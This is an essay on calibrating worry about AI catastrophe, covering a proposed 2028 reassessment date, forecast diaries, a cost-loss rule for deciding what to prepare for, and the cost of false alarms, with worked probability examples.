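*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, proposes a date for this kind of check. It suggests that people who focus on AI catastrophe should pause and seriously reconsider if the situation in January 2028 still feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025. The post compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls to a certain level. Its writer suspected that the sense of approaching doom was like a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

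The writer's explanation is that some people project an early emotional injury onto the world. That is very hard to test, and a danger can be real even if the people who worry about it are unhappy for other reasons. The idea of choosing a date in advance doesn't depend on this explanation.

Several replies objected to the date. One said that people with fairly short timelines mostly considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a calm start to 2028 would be weak evidence about roughly 80 percent of the forecasts on record. If one person had given transformation by then a 10 percent chance and a skeptic had given it 3 percent, the likelihood ratio of a quiet period would be 90/97, or about 0.93. Another commenter preferred 2032 or 2034 because they expected growth in computing power to slow around 2030 if AI had not transformed the world by then. One of *AI 2027*'s authors replied that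 he now gave a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028, so a quiet 2028 would be stronger evidence against his forecast than against most others.

Another reply pointed out that a calm 2028 would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any about how dangerous it will be. Yet another argued that the plan had the order backwards and that people should relax more now and work hardest as the end gets near, since those who exhaust themselves early will be of little use later.

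The end of 2027 makes more sense as a date for checking the forecast now than it did in 2025, because in November 2026 Lifland and his colleagues said they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Suppose a reader gives even odds to two views. Under the first, the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 is 60 percent, and under the second it is 5 percent. If it doesn't happen, the probability that the first view is right falls from 50 to about 30 percent. Jurkovic's Thanksgiving letter also named 2027, so early 2028 is a natural time to reread it.

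The weaker part of the proposal is the condition that things feel "basically like" 2025. By the end of 2026, AI's capabilities had changed enormously but most people's jobs had not, so two readers could easily disagree about whether the condition held. The writer admitted not knowing how to define it and asked for help. One commenter was more specific, saying it would be very encouraging if algorithms improved more slowly despite wide use of capable coding software.

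### Keeping a forecast diary

A forecaster can check whether her alarm predicts anything by keeping a record of it. On the first of each month, and whenever a release seems significant to her, she writes down the date, how alarmed she feels from 0 to 10, what prompted the feeling, and her probabilities for a few questions with deadlines. When a deadline passes, she adds the outcome. She needs the monthly entries so that she can also see how often the events happened when she was calm.

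Most of the questions should have deadlines within a few months. "Will a model be able to reconcile our firm's accounts without errors by June?" is better than a question about society in 2031. After a few years, with invented numbers, her record might look like this:

| | It happened | It didn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She was alarmed | 14 | 9 |
| She was calm | 6 | 21 |

She was alarmed before 14 of the 20 things that happened, or 70 percent, and before 9 of the 30 that didn't, or 30 percent. Her alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and her calm has one of 30/70, or 0.43. With only 50 entries, the true ratio for her alarm could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.3. These ratios apply only to questions about what models will soon be able to do, not to questions about jobs.

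The diary also lets her check her revisions before she knows any outcomes. She could borrow a test from *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of AI agents. She would plot each change in her probability against the probability just before it and fit a straight line. The line should be flat if her forecasts are consistent. If it slopes down, her high estimates tend to fall and her low ones to rise, which suggests overreaction. If it slopes up, she is becoming more entrenched in what she already believed.

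She should read a downward slope with some caution. If she writes 13 percent on a day when she could just as well have written 10, her next entry will probably be lower, and that alone makes the line slope down. Carlsmith says he is confident of disaster on some days and finds the whole argument far-fetched on others, and that other people report the same. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time. If so, an average over several days may be a better estimate than any one day's entry.

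### When to prepare

The forecaster doesn't have to know whether a change is coming to decide whether to prepare for it. If preparing costs *C* and would save her a loss of *L* if the event happened, then not preparing costs her *p* × *L* on average. She should prepare when that is more than *C*, which gives the cost-loss rule:

*prepare when p > C / L*

Suppose the two weeks of food that Jurkovic recommended would cost a household $200, but they would later eat nearly all of it, so the cost in waste and trouble is $40. If having the food would save them $2,000 worth of hardship when shops or payment systems shut down, storing it is worthwhile when the chance of such a shutdown is above 2 percent. A storm, a power cut or a cyberattack could cause one, so a household might well put the chance above 2 percent without having any view about AI. Jurkovic's 20 percent is the wrong number to use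 here because it refers to a catastrophe, not a shutdown.

A career change is much more expensive. Say an office worker could retrain as an electrician for $60,000 in fees and lost pay. If a quarter of office jobs disappear, not retraining would cost her $150,000 on average, allowing for the chance that she keeps her job. She should retrain only if the probability of those job losses is above 40 percent.

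| Preparation | Cost | Loss avoided | Worth it above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks of food | $40 | $2,000 | 2% |
| Evening course in a second skill | $3,000 | $40,000 | 7.5% |
| Retraining for another career | $60,000 | $150,000 | 40% |

With a 10 percent chance of large job losses, the evening course is worth taking and the career change isn't. Giving full weight to her feeling of imminence would have raised the forecast to 17 percent without changing either decision. Someone can therefore spend a lot of effort refining a probability that is too far from any of her thresholds to affect what she does.

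The rule counts every dollar equally, but a person with no savings should give more weight to losses she couldn't recover from. It also leaves out the value of waiting. She can wait a year and retrain if the evidence gets worse, but she has to stock up on food before the shelves are empty. Even if AI becomes able to do most office work, her forecast of job losses rises only to 20 percent, so she would probably wait for signs that employers were using it for that work.

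### Acting on a small chance

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post about early 2020 supports this rule. He excuses forecasters for giving the pandemic low odds, but not the journalists and officials who treated those odds as a reason to do nothing.

His evidence includes a survey he ran on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many frequent users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in the hope of being revived later. They gave this a 12 percent chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in the procedure gave it 15 percent. The people who had paid thought a 12 percent chance at a very long life was worth the price.

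He makes the same point about masks. Health agencies wanted strong trials before they recommended masks, and those trials didn't exist. He thought masks had perhaps an 80 percent chance of helping, which was enough to justify wearing a piece of cloth. He also argues that if reporters thought there was a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that would wreck the economy and keep people at home for months, that should have been the headline.

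This is convincing for masks and canned food, which cost little, but weaker for expensive measures. Suppose canceling all large events would cost a country $10 billion and save $200 billion if a pandemic came. Canceling would then be worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic were above 5 percent. The government should cancel the events at the 10 percent that Alexander imagines journalists had in mind, but not at the 3 percent that superforecasters gave for a rapid rise in cases. His claim that accurate prediction becomes "almost superfluous" for people who handle uncertainty well is therefore true only when the probability is well above or below the threshold.

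In his September column *It's time to cry wolf over AI*, Thomas Friedman (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI. He began with Donald Trump's remark in February 2020 that COVID-19 would in theory go away by April. Friedman thinks the disasters he has covered, such as 9/11 and COVID-19, shared a failure of imagination. He would rather be remembered as the boy who cried wolf for nothing than "as someone who got eaten by it."

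Friedman gives no probability, and he takes his examples from alarms that turned out to be justified. His argument depends on the loss being enormous and the downside of caution being small. To support the second claim, he quotes Eric Beinhocker of Oxford, who argues that airlines and drug companies grew so large because regulation made people trust them. If that is also true of AI, some rules would have very little downside. But Friedman also wants to slow AI down until people are sure they can control it, and he would need to count as a downside any delay to the new drugs and sources of energy he expects from it.

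He says he will stop warning people when the United States and China start working together to protect water systems, power grids and the internet. That is a clear condition, which most people who sound an alarm don't offer. But it depends on what governments do, so he could keep warning for years while the evidence of danger got weaker.

### What false alarms cost

If a household prepares whenever the chance of trouble reaches 2 percent, about 49 of every 50 preparations will turn out to be unnecessary. This hardly matters when the preparation is a cupboard of food, but it matters a great deal to someone who warns the public, because listeners remember false alarms. If each one makes 5 percent of the remaining audience stop listening, only about 8 percent will be left after 49 of them. Someone who warns only when the chance reaches 20 percent will raise about four false alarms for each real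 one, and will still have about 81 percent of the audience after those four. Someone who issues public warnings should therefore take lost credibility into account and set a higher threshold than she would use at home.

People have heard many such warnings already. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as disasters that were supposed to end civilization and haven't. It concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply, but concedes that each prediction needs to be judged separately. The list is weaker evidence than it looks. If the risk of nuclear war had been 0.5 percent a year since 1946, the world would have had about a two in three chance of avoiding one so far. Some warnings may also have helped prevent what they described, as Alexander suggests Zeynep Tufekci's warning about Ebola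 did.

The wording of a warning affects how much a miss hurts the person who made it. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay on climate, COVID and AI, argues that when someone extends a rising line and calls it humanity's possible fate, the warning sounds like a prophecy, even if the person's aim is to prevent that fate. Stating a probability should help, because an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen. But the 2028 proposal suggests that most people treat 10 percent either as nothing or as a certainty. If so, a forecaster who can't get the number across may do better to recommend a small precaution and explain why it is worth taking even if nothing happens.

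False alarms also harm the people who believe them. Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* describes how William Miller's followers forgave debts, gave away their belongings and left their fields unsown in the year before October 22, 1844. The 2028 proposal mentions milder reactions among people who worry about AI, such as asking whether it is ethical to have children or seeing no point in saving for retirement. It argues that fear helps people escape immediate danger but wears them out when the danger unfolds over decades.

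The cost-loss rule supports few of these sacrifices. Suppose $5,000 saved today would be worth $20,000 in retirement, after inflation. A worker who cares only about the average result should keep saving unless she thinks the money is more than 75 percent likely to be useless by then. Even Jurkovic's 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in 2027 is far below that. A farmer in 1844 who was 90 percent sure that Miller was right should still have sown his fields, as long as a winter without food would have been more than ten times as bad as wasting the seed and labor.
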